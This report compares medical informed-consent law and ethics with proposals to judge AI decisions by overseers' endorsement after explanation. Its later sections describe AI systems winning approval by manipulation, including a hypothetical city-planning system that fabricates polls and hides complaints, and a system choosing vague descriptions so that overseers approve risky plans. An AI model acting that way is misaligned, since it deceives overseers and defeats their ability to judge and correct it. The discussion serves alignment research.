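# Informed consent in medicine as a precedent for judging AI decisions by human endorsement after explanation

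## What informed consent requires, and the AI standard that resembles it

Informed consent is agreement to a medical intervention by a capable person who knows the relevant facts, understands them and is under no coercion. Doctors in most countries must obtain it before surgery and before many drugs and tests. Ethicists see it as a way of respecting patients' right to run their own lives. It is also a legal duty, and a doctor who breaches it can be liable for damages. In the United States and Britain, judges developed much of the doctrine during the twentieth century by deciding lawsuits brought by injured patients.

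The doctor knows medicine, but the patient has to live in the body and decides a question that he or she could not have answered without help. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Under this standard, which this report calls endorsement after explanation, the system explains a decision to a human overseer, and the decision is acceptable if the overseer judges it good after hearing the explanation. Nobody has nearly as much experience with this standard as medicine has with informed consent.

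### The five elements in one operation

In December 1958, Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk-typist, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, found an abnormality in his spine and told him he needed a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask about it, and Spence did not mention that roughly one laminectomy in a hundred ends in paralysis. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent his claim back for a jury to decide. This account comes from the court's opinion, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

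The usual account of what informed consent requires comes from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, gives their list as competence, voluntariness, disclosure, recommendation of a plan, understanding, expressing a decision and authorisation. The recommendation and the decision are steps in the conversation more than conditions on it. Without them, five elements remain: capacity (competence), disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation.

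Capacity is the ability to follow an explanation and make a decision based on it. Nothing suggests that Canterbury lacked this ability. He held a job and described his symptoms to three doctors. But he was legally a minor, because the age of majority was twenty-one, so Spence needed to deal with his mother, a widow in West Virginia.

Disclosure is what the doctor tells the patient before asking for a decision. The D.C. Circuit said it should cover the hazards of the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the likely result of leaving the condition untreated. For Canterbury, that meant at least the one per cent risk of paralysis, any other way of treating the pain, and what would probably happen to his back without surgery. When his mother asked over the telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation."

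Understanding is harder to establish. One practical sign of it, Wadden suggests, is that the patient can ask meaningful questions that a doctor could not answer by repeating the facts. If Canterbury had understood, he might have asked whether the paralysis would be permanent, or how bad the pain would have to get before the operation was worth the risk. The law demands less than this ethical ideal. In the D.C. Circuit's view, a doctor meets the legal duty by making a reasonable effort to convey enough information, even if the patient does not fully grasp it. The judges assumed, without measuring comprehension, that only an exceptional patient could fail to follow a plain explanation at least roughly. Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, describes a draft summary of American law that he helped write for the American Law Institute, a body of judges,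 lawyers and scholars. The draft keeps the court's position, basing liability on the doctor's reasonable efforts and not on what the patient took in.

Consent is voluntary when it is not coerced. Nobody forced Canterbury to have surgery, but the court would not infer much from a patient's silence, because the patient may be "ignorant, confused, overawed by the physician or frightened by the hospital." It therefore gave the doctor a duty to speak whether or not the patient asks.

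Authorisation is the act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong the person. Canterbury's mother signed a consent form at the hospital after the operation, and witnesses disagreed about whether she had already agreed by telephone. A signature is a record of authorisation, and one collected after surgery is weak evidence that anyone gave permission beforehand.

### When a doctor may proceed without it

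These requirements have four exceptions. One applies in an emergency, when the patient cannot consent and delay threatens more harm than the treatment does. The doctor may then treat without consent, after trying to reach a relative if time allows. If Canterbury had arrived unconscious with a crushed spine, Spence could have operated at once.

If a patient cannot legally consent and there is no emergency, the doctor must ask a parent or guardian to decide. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2024) points out that guidelines in the United States also direct doctors to seek the patient's own assent.

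A capable patient may also decline to hear the details, which is called a waiver. An adult in Canterbury's position could have told Spence to keep them to himself and do what he thought best. A waiver still respects the patient's choice, because the patient chose to leave the decision to the doctor.

Therapeutic privilege, the exception that has worried judges most, allows a doctor to withhold a risk when hearing about it would itself harm the patient, for instance by making him too distraught to decide rationally. Spence defended his silence by arguing that talk of paralysis might deter patients from surgery they needed, and that it might cause psychological reactions bad enough to spoil the result. The D.C. Circuit rejected the deterrence argument outright, because letting doctors stay quiet whenever the truth might lead a patient to say no would defeat the duty to disclose. It accepted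 that the risk of a psychological reaction could sometimes justify silence, but found no evidence that Canterbury was so fragile.

### Who decides what the patient hears

The strength of a duty to disclose depends on the test for what must be disclosed, and for most of the twentieth century doctors set that test themselves. The case that writers usually cite first, *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), did not address what a surgeon must explain to a willing patient. Mary Schloendorff said that she had agreed to an examination under ether and had forbidden any operation, and that surgeons had removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene followed, and she lost some of her fingers. In the New York Court of Appeals, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body," and that a surgeon who operates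 without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants. Cardozo described a right to refuse, and a legal guide from the LSU Law Center, at Louisiana State University, stresses that this was not yet informed consent.

The phrase "informed consent" entered the case law with the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Doctors injected dye into Martin Salgo's aorta to find a blockage, and he woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The court held that a doctor fails in his duty if he withholds facts that a patient needs for an intelligent consent, or plays down known dangers to win agreement. It also warned that describing every remote risk could frighten an apprehensive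 patient out of worthwhile surgery, and it told the trial judge to instruct the next jury that doctors have discretion, so long as it is "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent." It is not obvious how a doctor could use that discretion and still make full disclosure.

*Salgo*, decided by a state appellate court in 1957, dealt with what doctors disclose and created no test of whether patients understand it. Menon and colleagues overstate its importance when they attribute it to the US Supreme Court and credit it with establishing informed consent and requiring that patients understand what they hear. The court also overturned Salgo's award of $213,355, mainly because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on when it could infer negligence from the injury itself.

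Under *Canterbury*, the medical profession no longer decided what doctors had to tell patients. Most American courts at the time required doctors to disclose only the risks that other doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any such custom existed. It feared that judges would treat the lack of any custom as evidence that doctors customarily kept quiet, and that doctors testifying about custom would merely report what they themselves would have done. Its deeper objection was that a patient's right to decide is worth little if the doctor controls the information. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably weigh it in deciding whether to have the treatment.

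No fixed percentage determines whether a risk meets that test, because severity counts as well as probability. Among the earlier decisions the court cited, one required disclosure of a one per cent chance of hearing loss, while another did not require disclosure of a 1.5 per cent chance of losing an eye. The court left a jury to decide whether the one per cent risk in Canterbury's case met the test.

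The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position forty-three years later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a little over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. Her risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick in the mother's pelvis, was 9 to 10 per cent. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk because she thought serious injury to the baby was very unlikely and that if she raised the subject "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section." The baby's shoulders did stick, and the baby went without enough oxygen for up to twelve minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

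The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim. They applied the professional test, under which an omission is acceptable if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts it, and they treated only the tiny risk of a grave injury as relevant, not the one-in-ten risk of an obstetric emergency. Montgomery, a molecular biology graduate, had told her doctor more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but the courts held that she had never asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court overturned their decision. The case digest *Change in Doctors' Information Obligations* reprints the Supreme Court's test, which covers any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant, and any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, this particular patient would find significant. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* adds that, under the ruling, the significance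 of a risk depends on the facts of the case and cannot be reduced to a percentage, doctors must engage in dialogue with the patient, and the therapeutic exception is narrow.

McLellan stayed silent for much the same reason that Spence gave first. Both expected the information to change the patient's decision, and a risk that would do that is almost by definition material.

British judges have returned to doctors much of the decision about which alternative treatments to mention. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a 39-year-old man who died of a heart condition argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had thought them inappropriate because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis. Some doctors agreed with her, while others would have prescribed them. The court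 held that professional judgement determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention. Its press summary gives an example in which ten treatments are possible and the doctor rules out six with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. She must explain the remaining four, with their risks and benefits, but need not mention the other six. According to the law report, this holds even if other responsible doctors regard each of the six as reasonable.

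The UK Supreme Court rejected the family's test, partly because it would have left the law uncertain for the doctors who have to apply it. The judges also worried about bombarding patients with information and obliging doctors to present treatments they considered wrong. Counsel for the family had warned that, if the court rejected the test, a patient's options would depend on which doctor he saw. That still seems correct, since the patient chooses freely but only among the treatments the doctor decides to present.

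American law is no more generous on this point. The draft that Hall describes requires doctors to disclose only the existence and basic nature of important alternatives, not the particular risks and benefits of each. Part of the difficulty is how doctors think. Hall quotes the researchers Charles Lidz and Alan Meisel, who found that a doctor typically reaches a diagnosis and a preferred treatment early, partly unconsciously, and seldom has a set of alternatives in mind.

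Three standards of disclosure emerged from these cases. The professional standard requires a doctor to disclose what competent colleagues would disclose. Canterbury offered no evidence of what surgeons customarily said, and the judge at his first trial directed a verdict for Spence. The reasonable-patient standard requires disclosure of what an ordinary person in the patient's position would want to know, which lay jurors can judge without a surgeon's help once they have heard the risks. The individual-patient, or subjective, standard depends on what the particular patient would want to know. It fits the ideal best but is the hardest on doctors, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it because it would require them to guess at a patient's priorities. *Montgomery* adopts part of this standard, but holds doctors only to what they knew or should have known about the patient's concerns. Montgomery's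 repeated worries about her baby's size are the sort of evidence that would count.

American jurisdictions split almost in half between the professional and patient-centred approaches, and Hall reports no clear trend. The choice of standard appears to affect verdicts. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) examined 714 jury verdicts from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. Patients won 27 per cent of informed-consent cases in states with a patient standard and 17 per cent in states with a professional one. They won 36 and 37 per cent of other malpractice cases in the two groups, so a general friendliness to plaintiffs is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear whether the standard changes how doctors talk to patients. Hall cites early studies that found few observable differences between the two kinds of state, and he thinks the standards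 are converging as the profession itself adopts patient-centred norms, though he admits that this is partly a hope.

### What the patient would have decided

The D.C. Circuit required a patient to prove that the doctor failed to disclose a risk, that the risk came about and did harm, and that disclosure would have led the patient to refuse the operation.

The court adopted an objective test for that last point. Jurors ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with adequate information about the risks. They may hear the patient's testimony, but it should not dominate. By the time of a trial, the patient knows how things turned out. What he would have chosen is then a purely hypothetical question, and his answer "hardly represents more than a guess," influenced by the injury. Relying on it would expose the doctor to the patient's "hindsight and bitterness" and leave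 jurors to decide whether to believe speculation.

This rule protects doctors from patients who falsely claim afterward that they would have refused treatment. But it partly conflicts with the principle behind the doctrine, because the same court said that a patient is free to decide for any reason that appeals to him. If a patient would have refused for an odd but sincere reason, and a prudent person would have accepted, the patient had a right to the information but has no remedy for not receiving it.

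The test also failed to keep hindsight out of Canterbury's own case. He lost again at the retrial. Between the two trials he had chosen to have a second laminectomy, and Valley News, a New England newspaper, reported that this seemed to discredit his claim that he would have refused the first. *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary published by AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, also reports that the jury held the second operation against him. The inference looks weak, because a partly paralysed man with new back pain faced a different choice from the one he had faced at nineteen. In *Montgomery* the trial judge found that the mother would have declined a caesarean even with full advice, although her obstetrician had testified that she would certainly have asked for one. The Supreme Court also reversed that finding.

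### The standard for AI

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works fairly well when the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they cannot, because the output is a long program or a plan in a field they do not know, training rewards whatever looks good to them, including errors they do not notice.

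Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, has proposed a definition that would give such raters more to base their judgments on. An action is good "to the extent that I would judge it to be good," once he has heard "a detailed explanation assessing its advantages, disadvantages, and alternatives." He contrasts this with a more philosophical definition, under which an action is good if he would judge it so after long and idealised reflection. Nobody can carry out idealised reflection, but a developer could already have an AI system write an explanation and show it to someone. Christiano acknowledges that the explanations would come from AI systems trained to be compelling, so an overseer would have to tell good actions from bad ones using accounts optimised to persuade. He also suggests studying the problem first in humans, by having experts try to inform a layperson's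 decision. Doctors have long done roughly this when seeking informed consent, though not as an experiment.

The items in Christiano's explanation are close to those in the D.C. Circuit's disclosure, and they raise some of the same problems that lawyers have faced. The system that recommends an action would ordinarily also choose which alternatives to mention, as the cardiologist did in *McCulloch*. The word "would" raises the difficulty that the court faced over causation. An overseer who hears the explanation can answer directly, but a system that acts thousands of times a day will mostly have to predict what the overseer would have said.

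The parallel is imperfect in two ways. Canterbury was deciding about his own spine, while an overseer will often judge actions that affect other people. Also, a patient's consent permits an operation but doesn't excuse carelessness in performing it, whereas Christiano's definition uses the overseer's approval to determine whether an action is good.

| Clinical consent | Endorsement after explanation |
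|---|---|
| Doctor, who recommends a treatment | AI system, which proposes or takes an action |
| Patient, who decides about his or her own body | Overseer, who judges the action |
| Disclosure of risks, alternatives and the likely result of no treatment | Explanation of advantages, disadvantages and alternatives |
| Signature, which records that the patient permits the treatment | Endorsement, which counts the action as good |

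## The case that an informed yes makes a decision acceptable

A patient's informed yes comes close to settling whether many medical decisions are good, so letting an overseer's yes settle whether an AI's action is good may be less extreme than it sounds.

Suppose a singer has a throat tumour. A large operation would give her a 90 per cent chance of survival but destroy her voice, while a smaller one would spare her voice and give her a 75 per cent chance. If survival with her voice counts as 1, death as 0, and survival without her voice as some number *v* in between, the large operation is worth 0.9*v* to her and the small one 0.75. The large one is therefore better only if *v* is above about 0.83. The surgeon may know both percentages exactly and still not know which operation is better, because *v* depends on how much the singer values her voice. If she understands the percentages, her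 choice shows which operation is better for her. An accountant with the same tumour might choose the other operation, and both patients could be right.

Writers on consent usually begin with respect for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) describes how medicine moved during the twentieth century from trusting that "doctor knows best" to putting patients in charge of their own care. The singer's case gives a second reason for this change, which is that she knows better than her doctor how much her voice matters to her. That reason should persuade even a doctor who cares only about results.

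Few people could put a number on how much their voice matters to them, and a patient's choice between two real operations is probably better evidence of what she values than her answer to an abstract question. A surgeon who asked about her values and then calculated the best option for her would also take away a decision about her own body, and that would wrong her even if the calculation were right.

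The patient's choice reveals *v*, but not whether the figures of 90 and 75 are correct. If the surgeon has them wrong, the patient will choose just as confidently. The argument therefore works best where experts know the facts and people differ in what they want.

### Two meanings of informed consent

A signature does not show that the signer understood anything. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, which a patient gives when she substantially understands a proposal, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises a professional to carry it out. The other is effective consent, which is any consent that satisfies the rules of the relevant hospital, regulator or court.

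Authorising a plan is more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, without resisting but without giving permission. Someone who authorises an operation takes on responsibility for it and gives the surgeon the authority to perform it, and she has to understand that she is doing this.

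Their invented example of authorisation without effective consent is Carol, a nineteen-year-old whose identical twin needs a kidney after a car accident. Carol has long expected to face this choice, and she agrees to donate after talking it over with the transplant team and her friends. She knows what she is doing and wants to do it, but her consent is not legally valid because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one. Her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital.

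The opposite case is more worrying, and it comes from a North Carolina statute. As Faden and Beauchamp describe the law, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient did not. It was valid even if nobody had told the patient anything, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed if informed. Such consent supports neither half of the argument. If the singer signed without realising that she would lose her voice, her signature carries no information about *v*, and treating it as her decision hardly respects her.

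The gap also appears in research. *TwiC or treat?* examines trials within cohorts, in which patients can learn in advance that researchers may enrol them in later, still unspecified randomised trials. Patients in the control group may have agreed to random selection and the use of their data. The paper argues that they have not given autonomous authorisation, even though they have agreed to every procedure that affects them.

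Institutions need rules because they can check a form more easily than a state of mind. Faden and Beauchamp judge sets of rules by comparing them, and do not think anyone can name the percentage of consents that must be autonomous for a set to be acceptable. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that are not autonomous. Developers could compare procedures for overseeing AI in the same way, by measuring how many recorded endorsements come from people who understood the action rather than merely clicked.

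Faden and Beauchamp's account allows a plan to come from any source, including an AI system. It does not require disclosure if the patient already understands, as a physician undergoing a familiar procedure might. It does require understanding and freedom from control, which are hard to secure when the explainer is far more capable than the listener.

### What AI researchers have proposed

Christiano prefers his definition to idealised reflection because it would be "a lot more actionable," as he writes in *Human arguments and AI control*, on Arbital. The explanations would have to teach the overseer unfamiliar concepts and give the evidence against a conclusion as well as for it, so they might read more like arguments than ordinary explanations. Different parts of an explanation could serve different goals, so the overseer need not depend on one strategic explainer. Christiano does not claim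 to know that this can work, because a system may be able to reach conclusions that it cannot convincingly justify to anyone else.

Christiano suggests a test with human participants that needs a few experts, a judge who doesn't understand their field, a hard question and perhaps two to eight hours. The experts might be finance professionals advising a consumer, or physicists helping an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. Christiano assumes the experts don't care about the judge or the truth, and that the judge controls only their incentives. For example, the judge could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to attack it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. The judge succeeds by deciding nearly as well as the experts would have if they had cared. Researchers would check this against the experts' own answers or, where possible, the known truth. The same experts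 would play repeatedly against different judges, to give them a chance to discover any trick that works.

This is a harsher test than a consultation, since most doctors care about their patients. It also removes much of what made the singer's yes informative. A consumer's appetite for risk matters in a financial decision, but an undergraduate's values have no bearing on the result of a physics experiment. If the judges did well on physics, that would show that experts can convey their knowledge to laypeople by explaining it. The argument from patients' values depends on that assumption.

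Success with human experts might still not carry over to AI. The experts may be too polite to exploit a judge as ruthlessly as they have an incentive to, or they may be bad at deception. An AI system's thinking may also be much stranger to the judge than an expert's, and Christiano considers this a bigger problem than the difference in ability.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, starts closer to medical ethics. He imagines a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands the consequences. It waits until the owner has read the instruction booklet. It does not pry into the owner's private life, even if the answers would help it serve better, because people who ask for help with chores don't expect personal questions.

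The robot cannot ask its owner about everything, or she would have to approve every movement of its arm. If it knows she likes cream in her coffee, it can infer that she agrees to the cream. She also doesn't need to foresee every consequence. A trip to buy bananas will slightly change the weather somewhere, and she can consent to the trip without knowing how. But if the robot could foresee that walking to the shop in a particular way would cause hurricanes and an economic collapse, it would need her consent to those consequences too. Demski's standard is therefore close to the law's duty to disclose material risks, except that the robot must also check that she has understood.

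Another of his examples shows how consent differs from idealised reflection. A golem hates every moment of its existence and would prefer to die, but it sincerely believes it loves life and would need a very long time to discover the mistake. An AI system that acted on the golem's eventual conclusion might kill it now, whereas one that required its consent would leave it alive and might at most talk to it about what it wants.

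Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that consent might be easier for a system to learn than values. Human values are complicated, and a system that learns them slightly wrong can behave very badly. Informed consent is simpler, so a system that learned it reasonably well would probably behave acceptably, though less well than one that had learned exactly what people want. Demski is less hopeful, because the robot still has to work out what its owner believes and wants, which is most of the difficulty in learning values. Shah still seems partly right, because a robot that is unsure about consent does nothing, and in a house that mistake usually does little harm.

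Shah's company has since published a much more demanding standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a system as misaligned if it causes harm for reasons, found in the system or its training, that its designers would not endorse. Almost by definition, then, overseers could rule out misalignment if they were to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and "always correctly endorse" those outputs. Shah and colleagues call this informed oversight. Informed oversight does not cover accidents that the system itself could not foresee, such as a new compound turning out to have destructive properties.

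Knowing everything the AI knew goes far beyond what doctors tell patients when seeking consent. It includes rules of thumb that the system learned in training but cannot put into words, much as people cannot report their unconscious biases.

The condition "always correctly" is an even stronger assumption. An overseer who judges 99 per cent of actions correctly will misjudge 100 a day if the system takes 10,000. Her mistakes would also be systematic. Shah and colleagues list biases that may affect human raters, including a tendency to agree by default and to favour answers that match their own views. Tired raters may prefer longer answers. Training can teach a system to exploit these biases.

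The word "correctly" also changes the claim. If an informed yes made a decision acceptable, no informed yes could be incorrect. By requiring correct endorsement, Shah and colleagues treat the overseer as someone who detects good decisions and can make mistakes. Detecting the right answer is hard to distinguish from making it right when the singer chooses between operations, but not when someone judges a bridge design or a power grid.

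In practice the company aims lower, at what it calls amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI outputs. The goal is still a form of idealised reflection: feedback on a single output as good as a person could give if she understood all the system's reasons and could reflect without limit. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. No lawyer could check it quickly, but a second AI could point to a few suspect lines for a person to judge. They distinguish this from simply asking an AI to explain each output, because such explanations might be convincing but in bad faith.

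Anthropic gives users' agreement a narrower role. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have, including respect for "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview." If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. The user's choice prevails because the code is theirs, whether or not their fix is better.

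Askell and colleagues also seek agreement in the other direction, explaining Anthropic's rules in the hope that Claude will understand and agree with them. But they want Claude to keep certain safety commitments even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires breaking them. They worry that someone could use a clever argument to talk a model into doing something harmful. A persuasive model could likewise talk a human overseer into approving something harmful.

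### When the stronger party can produce the yes

Ramana Kumar, in *Consent across power differentials*, argues that a much more powerful party can manipulate any sign of another's wishes, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting, so when she picks the setting, she more or less picks the child's choice too. The problem remains even if she loves the child, and it grows with differences in intelligence, speed and private knowledge. A highly capable AI system would have all three advantages over its overseer.

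For Faden and Beauchamp, a yes that someone else controls is not an autonomous authorisation, which in principle rules out consent obtained by manipulation. This is not much help as a practical test, because a system that can manipulate the overseer's judgment of an action can presumably also manipulate her belief that nobody has manipulated her.

More persuasive explanations can make an overseer's yes weaker evidence that a proposal is good. Suppose half of a system's proposals are good, and she endorses 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Her yes then raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50 to about 82 per cent. Now suppose that more persuasive explanations raise her endorsement rates to 95 per cent for good proposals and 90 per cent for bad ones. She approves more of the good proposals than before, but her yes now raises the chance that a proposal is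 good from 50 to only about 51 per cent.

RLHF rewards whatever people approve, so a system trained with it may come to choose both its actions and its explanations because they are likely to win approval. A good doctor, by contrast, chooses a treatment on medical grounds and then asks for consent. Shah and colleagues imagine a city-planning system that was occasionally rewarded in training for changing people's minds. To give every neighbourhood the same layout, it persuades the planners, fabricates polls and hides complaints. It assumes residents would agree "if they knew better," but it has made sure nobody can check this hypothetical endorsement.

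As a partial remedy, Kumar proposes treating consent as an ongoing process, so that people can change their minds, seek recourse, and notice things they could not have anticipated when they agreed. This helps more with a city plan that residents can reverse than with an action whose harm is immediate and permanent. Kumar suspects that the only full solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but does not know what form that would take.

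Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can define manipulation well enough to forbid it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they do not. The difficulty extends beyond lies, because true facts also change what people want.

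Byrnes discusses several ways to define manipulation by an AI. A developer could compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but that would count useful information as manipulation. A developer could instead say that the AI manipulates her whenever it pushes her away from the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time to think. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but he asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether some people would go mad or end up believing falsehoods. He also has no idea how to train a system to aim at this standard.

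He rejects the option he finds most natural, an AI that supplies information and has no stake in what the person ends up wanting. To teach someone a difficult new idea, a system has to detect where she is confused and choose words that correct her. It therefore selects words for their effect on her beliefs, which in turn shape her desires. This is a serious problem for endorsement after explanation, because the better a system explains, the more it must steer the listener.

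Later approval cannot establish whether a decision was acceptable because, as Byrnes observes, a brainwashed person is happy to have been brainwashed. Under Christiano's definition, the overseer judges the decision only after the explanation has influenced them.

Byrnes has not shown that manipulation is meaningless. Fabricated polls are dishonest on any view, and a developer can forbid them. His argument applies to explanations made up entirely of carefully selected true statements. One commenter replied that a general intelligence has to divide problems among its own parts, which must avoid hijacking one another, so a natural standard of non-manipulation probably exists. The commenter admitted that this does not identify the standard.

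In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski says that Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects that she would adopt it on learning it. He warns against building a system to maximise endorsement, because people use imperfect rules of thumb to decide what to endorse, and the option that scores highest will probably exploit a flaw in those rules. His robot avoids some of this danger because it requires consent before acting but does not try to maximise it.

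Demski would aim instead at legitimacy, his word for the good reasoning that endorsement is meant to indicate. Society already refuses to recognise some agreements on these grounds, such as contracts that people sign while drunk. Under his proposal, an AI system would likewise disregard approval it had gained by manipulating people or seizing control of the channel through which they give feedback. This preserves the idea that an informed yes can make a decision acceptable, but it requires an account of which yeses count.

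Demski lists dozens of possible marks of legitimate reasoning instead of giving a short account of it. They include valid logic, credible assumptions, survival of attempts at refutation, and the absence of an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. AI systems would have to learn the rest gradually, in collaboration with human researchers. A commenter objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, so systems that start from slightly different ideas could end up in very different places. Demski concedes that a system that avoids many ways of manipulating people, but not all, could easily be catastrophic.

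## The case that consent gives permission but does not show that a decision is right

Suppose a postman with chronic back pain cares only about returning to work. His surgeon can fuse two of his vertebrae, which gives him a 50 per cent chance of returning, or refer him for a year of supervised exercise, which gives him a 60 per cent chance and no risk of infection. Reasonable doctors offer both. The postman repeats the figures correctly and nobody presses him, but he chooses the operation because his brother once had one. He has chosen badly by his own standard. If a hundred men like him did the same, about ten fewer would return to work than if they had all exercised.

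His consent is still valid, and without it the surgeon would commit battery by operating. But his consent does not change the 50 or the 60. Some philosophers conclude that consent only gives permission, and that whether the operation is a good idea is a separate question. If they are right, an overseer's endorsement might show that an AI system is permitted to act, but under Christiano's definition it must show that the action is good.

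### Waiving a claim

On this view, consent is a waiver. A person who consents sets aside a claim, such as the claim not to be cut open, for a particular person and act. (This sense of "waiver" is broader than the one in which a patient declines to hear the details.) Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, give the example of a kiss. When Yusef agrees that Shannon may kiss him, she no longer has a duty not to, whether or not the kiss is wise. Everyone else still has that duty, and Shannon may not cut his hair, or kiss him again tomorrow, without asking.

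In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) likewise describe consent as a way to set aside particular rights, obligations and prohibitions. The others stay in force. The postman has let the surgeon cut his back, but he has not released her from her duty to operate competently.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that consent matters because it gives patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She rejects the more common view that it protects autonomy, because writers use that word for a dozen different things and consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as reflective ones. She also denies that consent is enough to justify a treatment. Surgery with no medical purpose, or treatment by someone unqualified, can be wrong even if the patient agrees to it.

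*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's attack on the common answer but finds her replacement weak, because the principle she relies on does not establish that coercion is wrong. The paper proposes instead that consent expresses respect for persons and a liberal commitment to leaving certain decisions to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more practical objection, that preventing abuse can't be the only purpose of consent. If a doctor gives an excellent, honest explanation and then discovers that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, she should try again, even though nobody has deceived or forced anyone. Both objections concern why consent matters, and neither implies that a patient's consent shows the treatment to be good.

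### Consent to a description

O'Neill's most distinctive argument is that people consent to an action only as it was described to them. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, even though organs are made of tissue. A person can agree to an act as described without agreeing to everything that follows from the description, just as someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains hydrogen.

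The same is true of an act's consequences. In an earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) gives the example of someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. That person has not consented to receiving the bad news. She concludes that because people give informed and free consent to rather little, "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent."

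Longer consent forms do not solve the problem, because a description can always include more detail, and too much detail overwhelms the reader. O'Neill suggests giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, with easy access to more, and letting them withdraw consent where possible. Access to more information lets patients check that nobody is deceiving them, and the option to withdraw lets them check that nobody is coercing them. She admits that withdrawal works better for chemotherapy than for the removal of an appendix, which cannot be undone.

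Shared conventions also fill in much of what a description leaves out. Millum and Bromwich point out that when a patient lets a nurse "draw blood," both understand that she will put a thin needle in his arm and take a small amount. If she took two pints, she could not justify it by saying that he had agreed to let her draw blood. O'Neill's problem is therefore probably less severe in a clinic than her logic implies.

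This problem is likely to be worse for an overseer judging an unfamiliar plan. Suppose an AI system asks her to approve "rebalancing the load" on an electricity network, and the plan involves cutting power to a clinic for four minutes. She endorses the rebalancing, but no long-established convention determines whether her endorsement covers cutting the clinic's power. The system also wrote the description, and it could make almost any plan easier to endorse by choosing the right level of generality, without saying anything false.

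### How much a person has to understand

Consent can show less about a decision when a person needs to understand less to give valid consent. What Millum and Bromwich call the standard view requires the person to understand everything that the other side must disclose. The main international codes of research ethics include this requirement, but many clinical trial participants do not understand key facts about their trials. A common error is the therapeutic misconception, in which patients confuse the aims of research with those of their own medical care. If the standard view is correct, researchers have experimented on a great many people without valid consent.

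The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, thinks the standard view turns an ideal into a minimum requirement. He also objects that it makes investigators wholly responsible for what participants understand, and that it would require many ethical studies to stop.

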